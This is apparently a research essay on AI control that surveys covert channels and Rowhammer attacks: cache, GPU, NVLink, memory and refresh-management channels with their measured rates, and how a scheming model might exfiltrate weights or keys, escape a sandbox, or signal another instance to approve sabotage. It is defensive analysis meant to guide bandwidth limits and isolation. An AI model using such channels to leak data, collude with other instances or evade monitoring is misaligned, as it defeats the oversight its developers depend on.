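The approach goes back to Lampson, and the US government later put numbers on it.

### The Orange Book's thresholds

The US Department of Defense (1985) adopted the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, as its standard for judging secure computers. Covert channels mattered most on machines that held information at several levels of secrecy, where a malicious program working on secret files might signal to a user not cleared to read them. The Orange Book sorted computers into classes from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. From B2 upwards, developers had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the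 maximum rate of each one they found.

A section called *A Guideline on Covert Channels* attached three rates to this requirement. (It calls them "bandwidths", although it means what information theorists call capacity.)

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel counted as "high". Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and the department thought it wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary device displayed it.
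- Below 1 bit per second, a channel was acceptable in most applications.
- Above one bit in ten seconds, the system should, wherever possible, be able to record the channel's use so that administrators could detect a serious leak.

The department tolerated some leakage mainly because slowing a channel often slows the computer for its legitimate users too, and because many of the slower channels were "deeply ingrained in the system design". It regarded slow channels as a lower threat than fast ones, but it never called them harmless.

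In a later government guide, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, Gligor (1993) wrote that the limits of 1 and 0.1 bits per second were "not justified based on any specific policy", and that the right limit depends on what the computer holds. Two examples show how much the right limit can vary.

Gligor considered the threat negligible in one example, a computer that processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate that the Orange Book called high. Each image would take about 200 seconds to leak, so after an hour the sender would have leaked less than 0.2% of the collection. An audit would probably catch a longer transfer.

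The other computer generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, which would not have required auditing under the Orange Book, could leak a key in less than 11 minutes. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second instead. The acceptable rates for the two computers differ by a factor of five million, and an AI company may have both weights, which are huge like the image collection, and keys in the same building.

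### What the current standard asks for

NIST has kept the Orange Book's procedure without its numbers. Control SC-31 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue published in 2020, asks an organization to look for potential covert channels in its system and estimate the maximum rate of each. Three optional enhancements go further:

- test some of the channels to find out which ones an attacker could exploit
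- reduce the maximum rates to values that the organization chooses
- measure the rates in the place where the system actually operates, because laboratory figures may be significantly different

NIST does not demand more because completely eliminating covert channels, especially timing channels, is "usually not possible without significant performance impacts". The Orange Book gives much the same reason.

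Few organizations have to do any of this. CSF Tools' *SC-31*, a reference page on the control, shows that it is in none of NIST's low, moderate or high baselines, the sets of controls NIST recommends as a starting point. It therefore applies only where someone selects it. NIST did not list SC-31 among the changes when it updated the catalogue in August 2025.

NIST considers covert channel analysis (SC-31) meaningful where information might cross between security domains, such as when a system holds export-controlled data and connects to outside networks. An AI company is in a similar position if it keeps valuable weights on servers that customers reach over the internet. If it selected SC-31, it would still have to choose its own bandwidth limit, and the standard doesn't suggest one.

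### Why tolerating a few kilobits per second is cheaper

In a May 2026 study of data-centre monitoring, MIRI makes the most detailed recent argument for tolerating a slow channel. It concludes that accepting leaks of a few kilobits per second makes the defences much cheaper and simpler, and estimates that the parts for one possible design would cost under 1% as much as the computers they would guard.

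The Shannon–Hartley formula explains much of why limiting a channel is easier than eliminating it. When a signal is far weaker than the noise, the channel's capacity is roughly proportional to the signal's power. MIRI calculates that holding a radio channel one gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second requires keeping the signal's power to no more than about one part in 1.4 million of the noise. By the same formula, a limit of 1 bit per second would require a further thousandfold reduction, and no finite amount of shielding and jamming would bring the capacity to zero.

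A tolerance also shortens the list of channels the defender has to deal with. MIRI leaves out magnetic and thermal channels, for example, because their low frequencies keep them slow.

However, MIRI's adversary is a state, not an AI model. The state has signed an international agreement on AI, owns the data centre, and wants to break the agreement without the inspectors noticing. MIRI worries about secret training and undeclared use of models, for which a few kilobits per second would be of little or no use. It contrasts this with ordinary security, where a single mistake may leak the secret the defender is guarding.

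The same physics applies to a scheming model, but a model would normally be limited to the components already in its hardware. That makes it an easier opponent in this respect than the one MIRI has to allow for, a state that could hide transmitters or optical fibre inside its servers.

The deterrence argument applies less well to AI control. In MIRI's scenario, a state loses if inspectors catch it cheating once, so each extra sensor makes cheating less attractive. A company that catches a model can shut it down but cannot recall a leaked key, and nobody knows whether the risk of detection would deter a scheming model. MIRI also says that its conclusions come from a three-week research sprint, and it expects that governments would want to build and attack a prototype before trusting the design.

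### How long a transfer takes

Transfer time is the payload size in bits divided by the rate. At 5,000 bits per second, sending the 70 gigabytes (560 billion bits) of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 112 million seconds, or about 3.5 years. The table gives transfer times for four payloads, calculated the same way and assuming that the channel runs without interruption or error.

| Rate | 10-bit signal | 256-bit key | 70 gigabytes of weights | 1 terabyte of weights |
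|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s | 10 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 18,000 years | 250,000 years |
| 10 bit/s | 1 second | 26 seconds | 1,800 years | 25,000 years |
| 1 kb/s | 0.01 seconds | 0.26 seconds | 18 years | 250 years |
| 5 kb/s | 0.002 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 3.5 years | 51 years |
| 100 kb/s | 0.0001 seconds | 0.003 seconds | 65 days | 2.5 years |

The weights are safe for practical purposes at 1 kilobit per second, since any current model will be obsolete long before the transfer ends. But a channel of 100 kilobits per second could leak all of the smaller model's weights in about two months, so anyone who calls a channel "slow" needs to state its data rate.

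*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that an attacker can shorten the transfer time for weights by compressing them first. If compression made the 70-gigabyte model ten times smaller, sending it at 5 kilobits per second would take about four months instead of 3.5 years.

Several channels can also run at once. Gligor advised evaluators to add up the rates of parallel channels, although the Orange Book did not require it. MIRI's proposal would allow around a kilobit per second or more for each rack or group of racks. If a data centre had 100 such groups and each leaked 5 kilobits per second to its own receiver, the combined rate would be 500 kilobits per second, and 70 gigabytes would take 13 days. A company that wants to protect its weights therefore needs a limit for the whole site.

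Real channels rarely reach their theoretical capacity, which would slow the model further, and a transfer that lasts months has to survive restarts, repairs and the replacement of the model itself. The thief would probably also need most of the weights before any of them were useful, whereas each stolen satellite image has some value on its own.

### Caps on everything that leaves the building

A bandwidth limit applies the same reasoning to ordinary network traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calls such limits a strong guarantee and reports that Anthropic uses them.

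The cap on outgoing data can't be too low, because customers need to receive the model's answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing those answers before sending them. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a company could lower the cap and still send customers their answers.

The cap also covers a hardware channel that ends inside the building, because the data still has to cross the network to get out. If one program passes data to another through a shared cache, for example, the data counts toward the cap when the second program sends it out. The cap doesn't cover a radio signal that leaves through the wall, so the company has to add the radio channel's capacity to the network allowance to find out how much could escape in total.

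The radio channel may add very little to a model's ability to smuggle out its weights. If the 10 gigabytes were a daily allowance, the cap would permit an average of about 930 kilobits per second, and a radio channel of 5 kilobits per second would raise the total by about half a percent. A model that could disguise pieces of its weights as permitted output could send 70 gigabytes in a week, so the company would do better to lower the cap or inspect the output than to shield the building. This would change only if the cap were nearly as low as the radio channel's capacity.

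### Keys and brief signals

A limit on the channel's speed that protects the model's weights may not protect a cryptographic key. Even at 1 bit per second, which the Orange Book treated as the limit of what was acceptable, a 256-bit key takes less than five minutes to leak. The company could replace its keys often enough that each one expires before the model finishes sending it. In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) accept slow channels in a similar situation, where military information stops being secret before it can leak.

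But a 256-bit key that lasts an hour is safe from complete disclosure only if the channel carries less than about 0.07 bits per second (256 bits / 3,600 seconds). At 5 kilobits per second, the company would have to change the key about 20 times a second. Even part of a key helps a thief, because each bit they learn halves the number of possible keys left to try.

It is easier to keep keys where the model's code cannot read them. NIST lists a hardware-protected key store as one option for protecting keys. Such a store can use a key on a program's behalf without revealing it, so the program cannot leak the key, but it may still be able to misuse the key while it has access to the store.

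Short messages also expose a flaw in capacity as a measure of danger. Capacity is an average over an unlimited time, so it can hide a burst at the beginning. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel that sends its first bit in one unit of time, its second in two units, its third in four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 units, so the average rate is

n / (2^n − 1)

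This approaches zero as n grows, so the channel's capacity is zero, yet it delivers four bits without error in 15 units of time. Another of their examples also has zero capacity, though it transmits 100 bits perfectly in the first unit and only noise after that.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It specifies how many bits may leak, in what time, and how accurately they may arrive. So for an AI company, a limit such as "10 bits per second on average" is incomplete without a cap on how much may leak in any one minute or hour.

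No practical limit on the channel would stop the shortest signals. Suppose a control protocol uses one instance of a model to check another's work, and relies on the two being unable to coordinate. A single bit could tell the checker to approve sabotage. Proctor and Neumann found that even a channel so noisy that it carried only a millionth of a bit per second would deliver the answer to a yes-or-no question in almost twelve days. Designers who take the middle view should assume that instances sharing hardware can exchange a few bits, and choose a protocol that works anyway, such as one that uses a different model, which they have better reason to trust, as the checker.

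### Is the capacity known?

This assumes that the company knows roughly how much its channels can carry, and Proctor and Neumann doubted that anybody did. They thought it was generally infeasible even to identify every covert channel in a system, and noted that formal methods, which the Orange Book required for its highest class, tend to miss timing channels. They suspected that the Orange Book tolerated slow channels mainly because nobody knew how to build a practical system without them. They argued that most installations should avoid covert channels altogether, and proposed a network of separate computers in which each processor handles only one level of secrecy.

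Defenders of a limit can reply that they don't need the exact capacity, only a figure that it cannot exceed. For a known channel inside a computer, Gligor described how to calculate one. The evaluator assumes that there is no noise and that no other program gets in the way, then measures the fastest operations that the sender and receiver could use. In the simplest version, the maximum rate is

1 / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs)

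where Ts is the average time the sender needs to set the signal, Tr is the average time the receiver needs to read it and prepare for the next one, and Tcs is the time the processor takes to switch between the two programs. For one channel in an operating system called Secure Xenix, the total was 21.15 milliseconds per bit, which gives about 47 bits per second. A more rigorous method based on information theory gave almost the same answer. Noise and competing programs could only make the real channel slower.

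Designers who plan for future models need a channel's calculated maximum rate rather than the best rate that researchers have demonstrated. A demonstrated rate is only a lower bound on what the channel can carry, and a more capable sender might exceed it.

The Shannon–Hartley formula gives the maximum data rate for signals that leave the machine. MIRI goes further and argues that the number of independent physical channels is finite, so a defender can cover them all. It concedes that this is "a strong claim" and invites readers to find gaps in its list.

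The reply is convincing for channels that people have identified and measured, but it gives no figure for those they have overlooked. Auditing is unlikely to supply one, because covert signalling can look like innocent activity and, as Gligor warned, a sender who encrypts the data also hides what has leaked.

How much an overlooked channel matters depends on the payload. To move a terabyte of weights within a year, the channel would have to carry about 250 kilobits per second, and a channel that fast is harder to miss than a slow one. A company can therefore underestimate its total leakage by a wide margin and still protect its weights. But even a small error could expose a 256-bit key that the model can read, because an overlooked channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak the whole key in 43 minutes.

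## How much can pass between programs that share a processor or GPU

In published tests, two cooperating programs on the same computer have exchanged data at rates from a small fraction of a bit per second to 44 million bits per second. The rate depended on which components they shared and how well the researchers designed the channel. The higher rates are far above the few kilobits per second that MIRI would tolerate. How much they matter for AI control depends on where the two programs have to run and what the receiver can do with the data.

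### How one program slows another

A processor's cache holds only a few megabytes, so a program that loads a lot of data pushes out other programs' data. Those programs then have to fetch it from main memory when they next need it, which takes measurably longer. One program can therefore send a signal by using the cache heavily or leaving it alone, while another receives the signal by timing its own work.

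Cloud companies divide a computer among customers by running virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor gives each virtual machine its own memory, but virtual machines on the same chip generally share a cache.

### Cache channels in the cloud

Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009), in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, tested whether an attacker could get a virtual machine onto the same computer as a chosen target. They used EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, and rented most of the targets themselves. Each attempt used 20 attacking virtual machines and cost a few dollars. In 12 of 30 attempts, at least one of these machines ran on the same computer as the target.

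The researchers also measured how fast neighbouring virtual machines could signal to each other. A channel through the cache carried about 0.2 bits per second. Channels through the memory connection and the hard disk carried only 0.006 and 0.0005 bits per second, although the researchers had not tried to speed those two up.

Ristenpart and colleagues did not consider the cache channel a major threat to most cloud customers, because two cooperating programs could usually communicate over the network. They thought such channels would matter where a sandbox or similar mechanism forbids communication, as is the case for an untrusted model.

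Eight years later, in *Hello from the Other Side*, Maurice, Weber and colleagues sent nine megabytes of image data between two virtual machines on EC2 at 362 kilobits per second, with no errors in the data that arrived. This is about 1.8 million times the 2009 rate, and much of the improvement came from a better design. In 2009, the receiver had to wait for the hypervisor to hand its processor core to another virtual machine before it could measure anything. The 2017 sender and receiver ran at the same time on different cores and communicated through a large cache that all the cores share.

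Both programs in the 2017 experiment had only ordinary user rights, but they had to run on the same processor chip. Maurice and colleagues arranged this by renting an entire physical machine, so their experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could get two programs onto the same chip.

It is good evidence that noise alone is a weak defence. Other programs' activity had badly disrupted earlier cache channels. In one that Maurice and colleagues cite, adding a third virtual machine cut the raw rate from 215 to 81 bits per second and raised the share of wrong bits from 5% to 28%. By the formula for channels with errors, capacity fell from about 152 bits per second to about 12. The formula overstates capacity because it assumes that errors only flip bits. The receiver also misses bits when the operating system pauses it, and records bits that nobody sent when the sender is paused.

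Maurice and colleagues dealt with these problems by borrowing error-handling techniques from wireless networks. Their channel still carried 274 kilobits per second without errors while a third virtual machine ran a very heavy artificial load. However, the sender and receiver could not set up the channel if that load was already running when they first tried to detect each other.

Newer demonstrations are not necessarily faster. *Shesha* (2024), a search for leaks in recent Intel processors, reports a channel of 2 kilobytes per second with 87% of the bits correct, which gives a capacity of about 7 kilobits per second after accounting for errors. The sender and receiver had to run on the same core, a stricter condition than sharing a chip.

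Mullen showed on Multics that a program can tell whether a file is already in main memory by how long it takes to read. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) reports measurable timing differences of the same kind between virtual machines, and between containers (isolated environments that share one operating system), when the host caches files that both sides can use. Because the cached copies are in main memory, moving the two programs to different cores would not remove the effect.

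### Two programs on one GPU

A GPU is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once, and AI companies use GPUs to train and run their models. An NVIDIA GPU contains many clusters of processing units (the H100 has 132). Within each cluster, almost every request for data goes through a single component, the load/store unit. If two programs run on the same cluster and one floods this unit with requests, the other's requests take longer. A sender and receiver can use this delay to communicate, as they can with a processor's cache, but on a GPU they can use all the clusters in parallel.

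Han and Talbot (2026) built covert channels on two parts of the GPU load/store unit in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*. The faster channel peaked at 44 megabits per second on the H100, 27 on the older A100 and 20 on the even older V100. The slower one reached 29.3, 18.0 and 11.4 megabits per second on the same GPUs. In every case, fewer than 1% of the bits arrived wrong.

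These are totals for a whole GPU with one sender and one receiver on every cluster. A single H100 cluster carried about 333 kilobits per second, close to the rate of the 2017 cache channel. The channel has become faster on newer GPUs because they have more clusters and each cluster supports faster signalling.

Neither program needed special privileges, but they had to share the GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which runs several programs on one GPU at once. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) calls MPS unsuitable for sharing a GPU among several users, because a fatal fault in one program also stops the others. A cloud company therefore has a good reason not to run different customers' programs together through MPS. An AI company might still use it for its own jobs, which could include programs written by two instances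 of the same model.

AI companies use H100s and A100s, but Han and Talbot report no test of the channel with a third program competing for the load/store unit. A busy AI workload would add noise and leave the sender and receiver less of the unit's capacity. The rate of 44 megabits per second is best read as a peak for two cooperating programs that have the GPU to themselves.

NVIDIA also offers Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides a GPU into partitions, each with its own clusters and memory. Han and Talbot say that because each customer gets separate clusters, MIG stops a related attack in which one program slows another by a factor of several hundred. MIG should stop their covert channel for the same reason.

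MIG partitions still share the connection to the rest of the computer and a cache of memory addresses, according to *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025). The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reports that the shared address cache was enough to create a covert channel.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) also describes two covert channels on NVIDIA's GH200, a data-centre module that combines a processor with a GPU. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses data in the processor's memory and moves the busiest data to the GPU's own memory. All the partitions share these counters and the driver software that responds to them. Two programs in separate partitions exchanged about 8,500 bits per second through the counters, with 1.5% errors. A second channel, which relied on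 delays in the driver, carried 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors. The programs did not need administrator rights.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it does not consider them a security issue. It said that the side-channel leakage was coarse and that untrusted customers do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attack doesn't require the two customers to share an NVLink connection. Coarse leakage is also less reassuring when the sender is cooperating, since at 8,500 bits per second it can send a 256-bit key in 0.03 seconds.

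### Programs on different GPUs

Giving each program its own GPU removes the shared clusters, but servers for large models usually link their GPUs together. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) put the sender and receiver on separate GPUs connected by NVLink. When both programs use the link at once, each one's transfers take longer.

They tried two designs. One measured these delays, and the other read NVIDIA's performance counters, which show programmers how much traffic the link is carrying, including traffic from other programs. Each test sent 10,000 random bits five times.

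| Design | Google cloud machine, eight V100s | Local server, eight P100s |
|---|---|---|
| Timing delays | 70.59 kb/s, 4.78% errors | 60.71 kb/s, 1.86% errors |
| Performance counters | 1.88 kb/s, 7.50% errors | 1.39 kb/s, 8.80% errors |

The timing channel had a higher raw bit rate on the cloud machine than on the local server, but it also made more errors there. If all the errors were flipped bits, the capacities would be about 51 kilobits per second in the cloud and 53 on the local server. The counter design was slower because reading the counters takes time, and its readings were noisy.

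Neither design needed superuser rights, but the two programs had to run on the same server or inside the same virtual machine. The counter design also needed a driver that lets ordinary users read the counters, and NVIDIA has let administrators block that access since 2019.

The evidence for leaks between virtual machines is more limited. Zhang and colleagues split a rented cloud machine into two virtual machines and used the counters in one to identify which of 50 cartoon characters the other was drawing, with about 88% accuracy. This was a side channel, and they did not demonstrate a covert channel between the virtual machines. They note that the timing method would not work there because isolation prevents an attacker in one virtual machine from directly creating contention with a program in the other.

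The test machines were laid out much like AI servers, with eight connected GPUs. But the P100 and V100 are old, and the researchers left later versions of NVLink for future work. They also report no competing traffic during the covert transmissions. GPUs working together on a large model exchange data over these links all the time, and that traffic would probably slow the channel or add errors.

Zhang and colleagues found no complete fix. The timing design would still work if the counters were blocked. Blocking precise clocks would interfere with legitimate programs, and an attacker could often find or build another clock. They also considered monitoring the link for suspicious use, but an existing detection system they examined works only within a single GPU.

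Programs on different GPUs can interfere with each other even without a direct link, because both GPUs may use the server's main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that heavy writing by one GPU could slow another GPU's reads by a few hundred nanoseconds. The slowdown depended on both how much data the GPU wrote and how widely the writes were spread across memory. They attribute the slowdown mainly to the extra work of looking up memory addresses.

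This channel is much slower. At 20 bits per second, a 512-bit message arrived without errors, and repeat tests had 1% to 2% of bits wrong. One test at 50 bits per second had 0.5% of bits wrong. At 100 bits per second the error rate rose to about 9%, which leaves a capacity of about 56 bits per second, so doubling the speed from 50 gained little. The first transmission was no better than guessing because the researchers had not yet calibrated the receiver.

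The sender and receiver each ran ordinary GPU code without superuser rights. The covert tests used a server with six of NVIDIA's RTX PRO GPUs, whereas companies use linked H100 machines for the largest models. Song and colleagues made sure no unrelated GPU jobs were running. In a separate test on a workstation, heavy memory use by CPU programs did not hide the signal.

In four different tests, the receiver also failed to detect a real AI workload that was not set up to send a signal. The workload ran on vLLM with LMCache, a standard combination of serving software, and probably went undetected because it wrote to main memory in short bursts or at a low average rate. This result is reassuring about eavesdropping but much less so about covert channels, because a cooperating sender can create whatever traffic the channel needs.

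The best defence was to put the two GPUs' data on separate memory controllers, the components that handle access to main memory. With a shared controller, the sender's activity slowed the receiver's reads by 336 nanoseconds, and with separate controllers the difference was 0.3 nanoseconds. Song and colleagues have not measured how much this would reduce performance. They also tested having a victim pad its memory use so that different activities look alike. An eavesdropper could then only guess at the victim's activity, but a covert sender would have no reason to pad its own memory use.

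### Where the data ends up

The table shows how long each channel would take to transmit a key or the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, assuming the channel runs continuously at its raw rate.

| Study | What the programs shared | Rate | 256-bit key | 70 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ristenpart and colleagues | Processor cache | 0.2 bit/s | 21 minutes | 89,000 years |
| Maurice and colleagues | Processor cache | 362 kb/s | 0.0007 seconds | 18 days |
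| Han and Talbot | Clusters of one H100 | 44 Mb/s | Under 0.0001 seconds | 3.5 hours |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Counters on one GH200 | 8.5 kb/s | 0.03 seconds | 2.1 years |
| Zhang and colleagues | Link between two GPUs | 71 kb/s | 0.004 seconds | 92 days |
| Song and colleagues | Main memory | 20 bit/s | 13 seconds | 890 years |

All these transfers leave the data inside the same machine. Even the H100 channel would only copy the weights from one program to another, and only if the sender could already read them. The receiver would still need a network connection or some other way to get them out.

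A bandwidth limit on that exit would then matter more than the speed of the internal channel. If the receiver could send 10 gigabytes a day, the H100 channel could supply that much in about half an hour, and the receiver would have to wait until the next day to send more. With the 2017 cache channel, the bottleneck would be the channel itself, which could supply only about 4 gigabytes a day.

Small secrets are at greater risk. If a sandboxed program can read a key and a neighbouring program has internet access, the neighbour could receive the key within seconds through any of these channels except the one from 2009. It could then send the key out in a message too short for a bandwidth limit to stop. Because the sandbox has no network connection of its own, the company might believe it is offline.

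Instances can coordinate without sending data out of the system. Even at 20 bits per second, a 10-bit signal takes only half a second, so instances that share hardware could exchange the few bits that the middle view allows for, provided both can run code on it. This condition is especially important for GPUs, because a model that only writes text does not choose the instructions the GPU executes, whereas a model doing machine-learning research may be allowed to run its own GPU programs.

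The two instances would also need to agree on how to signal. In each of the six studies, the same researchers wrote both the sender and the receiver. Copies of one model might independently settle on the same method, or might have agreed on it earlier through an ordinary channel, but none of the studies tested either possibility. Another program on the same hardware that does not cooperate cannot act as a receiver unless the model can take it over, perhaps using a memory fault such as Rowhammer.

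An AI company that runs its own servers, unlike a cloud customer, can decide which programs share a machine. In public clouds, attackers can still get their programs onto the same machines as chosen targets, and Zhang and colleagues cite successes on Google Cloud Run. Ristenpart and colleagues concluded that not sharing machines was the only unconditionally safe protection against leaks between virtual machines. They suggested letting customers pay for machines that nobody else could use, and estimated that a customer would need to pay for at most one machine's worth of unused capacity for each type of virtual machine. An AI company could similarly reserve machines for each group of programs that it allows to communicate, and keep sandboxed programs off any machine that also runs a program with internet access.

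## What Rowhammer adds

Keeping sandboxed programs on separate machines from programs with internet access works only while the sandbox is secure. Rowhammer can break the sandbox. Researchers have used it in programs with ordinary user rights to take full control of computers.

### How one row disturbs another

Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks away, so the computer has to refresh every row before the bits fade. In DDR5, the current standard for main memory, it normally does this every 32 milliseconds. Opening a row to read it also drains a little charge from the rows beside it. If a program makes the computer open rows often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

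Denser chips are more vulnerable to Rowhammer because their cells are smaller and closer together, so they interfere with each other more. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues, 2023) cites a tenfold drop, in less than a decade, in the number of times a row must be opened to flip a bit.

The Rowhammer fault was already widespread when Kim, Daly and colleagues described it in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014). They tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and produced bit flips in 110 of them, or 85%.

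### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

A random flip often only crashes a program or corrupts a result. Attackers look for flips in more useful places, such as a page table, the record of which parts of physical memory each program may use. A flip there can give a program access to memory that belongs to the operating system. The program can then grant itself root (administrator) rights, and the sandbox no longer restrains it.

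Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) used *Phoenix*, a Rowhammer attack they disclosed in September 2025, to flip bits on all 15 DDR5 modules they tested. They obtained root on a desktop computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. DDR5 had earlier seemed to resist Rowhammer, as Jattke (2024) reported flips on only one of ten DDR5 modules chosen at random.

The two samples are not directly comparable, because all 15 modules came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix. Still, much of the difference came from a better attack. Marazzi and colleagues had worked out how the memory's built-in defence behaves, which earlier researchers had not done for DDR5.

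### The attacks on GPUs

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, caused the first Rowhammer bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000 workstation card with GDDR6 graphics memory. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, reports that they found only eight flips in the four sections of memory they tested. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that one flip was enough to cut a machine-learning model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

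This matters for control protocols that use one model to check another's work. If both run on the same GPU, the untrusted model's code might be able to damage the checker. A collapse to 0.1% accuracy would be easy to notice, but a subtler change might not be. *PrisonBreak*, a 2025 paper by Coalson and colleagues, reports that 25 or fewer well-chosen bit flips can remove a language model's trained refusals.

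Four more GPU attacks followed in 2026. All of them, like GPUHammer, worked on the A6000, so comparing their flip rates shows how much the attacks improved on the same model of card.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Control of the host computer, with the IOMMU off |
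| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Root on the host, with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Control of the host computer, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Root on the host, with error correction on |

The IOMMU restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. It offers no protection on many machines because the BIOS disables it by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

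GPUBreach is especially relevant to exfiltration because an attack like it could give a covert sender secrets that it could not otherwise read. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, the attackers could read secret keys used by NVIDIA's library for post-quantum cryptography.

The flip rates and the GPUThor results come from *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Lin and colleagues also tested three related cards, the A4000, A4500 and A5000. The A5000 was the most vulnerable, with about 378,000 flips per gigabyte. The A6000 is the only card on which they demonstrated that the attack gains root with error correction on. They had rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let them turn error correction on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly reports that the attack gained root on all four cards with error correction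 on.

### Where the countermeasures fall short

Memory makers' first defence is target row refresh, which detects rows that a program opens unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. But it can track only a few rows at a time, and attackers have repeatedly bypassed it. Taneja and Qureshi (2025) explain in *RogueRFM* that the DDR5 standard therefore added refresh management, which sets aside time for the memory to run its own defences.

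The processor has to send the commands that provide this time. In *McSee*, Jattke, Marazzi and colleagues (2025) recorded the traffic between processors and memory. They found that neither Intel's nor AMD's processors sent these commands, although a third of the DDR5 devices they tested needed them for proper protection.

A stronger method, per-row activation counting (PRAC), counts how many times each row is opened. Google helped develop its standard but acknowledges in *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* that current DDR5 systems do not support PRAC. Google also considers memory encryption of no real value against Rowhammer unless the system can verify that the encrypted data has not changed.

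Refreshing memory more often leaves less time for bits to flip. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix but slowed the computer by 8.4%. This is a useful stopgap, though a better attack might need less time between refreshes.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that help it detect and repair errors. The common version on GPUs can correct one wrong bit in a small block of data and detect two, but it may "correct" three wrong bits to another wrong value without reporting an error. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on after GPUHammer, and AMD's customer notice, *GPUHammer*, gives similar advice. This advice was sound at the time because ECC stopped the first four GPU attacks.

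GPUThor produced enough bit flips to defeat ECC. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues recorded 94 errors on the A6000 that ECC detected but could not correct, and one silent error that it handled incorrectly without reporting. They judged 26 of the 94, and the silent one, suitable for gaining privileges. The silent error led to root access even with the IOMMU on. After a detected error, the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop all its programs. On a host with the IOMMU off, the exploit finished before that happened.

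The attack took under two minutes, but only after about four days of searching for suitable memory cells on the card. Vulnerable cells differ from card to card, so a model that gets a different GPU every few hours might never finish the search, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The attack can also leave evidence. Trying to cause bit flips with ECC on produced about one uncorrectable error an hour, and within 18 hours the card had flagged itself as eligible for replacement. An administrator who monitored errors would have had good reason to investigate. But Lin and colleagues warn that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and a silent error does not trigger the card's repair mechanism. They also describe a slower search that avoids uncorrectable errors.

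NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU, monitoring errors and reviewing how users share GPUs. The company warns against treating ECC as a complete solution. A driver update cannot fully fix the problem either, because the weakness is in the memory itself.

### Defences that create a timing channel

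Some of the better defences can themselves carry messages. When a program opens a row too often, PRAC, one such defence, makes the processor stop using that part of memory while the neighbouring rows are refreshed. Another program using the same part of memory can detect the delay, so a sender can signal by causing or not causing pauses.

Bostancı, Canpolat and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses*, named this kind of attack LeakyHammer. They measured 38.6 kilobits per second through PRAC and 48.6 through a form of refresh management. Both figures come from a simulated computer, since the two defences are optional parts of the DDR5 standard. Under noise from about ten times the memory activity of a demanding four-core workload, the channels still carried 27.8 and 46.2 kilobits per second.

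*When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) gives similar rates for PRAC: 39 to 124 kilobits per second if the sender and receiver share a row of memory, and 11 to 41 if they do not.

In *Not so Refreshing*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated a covert channel on a real GPU. They used delays from refresh management to send more than 50 kilobytes per second through one section of the GPU's memory, with 0.03% errors. That is about 400 kilobits per second, slightly faster than the cache channel that Maurice and colleagues built in the cloud. The refresh management channel would not work on the Intel and AMD processors in *McSee*, because those processors never send the commands that cause the delays and protect against Rowhammer.

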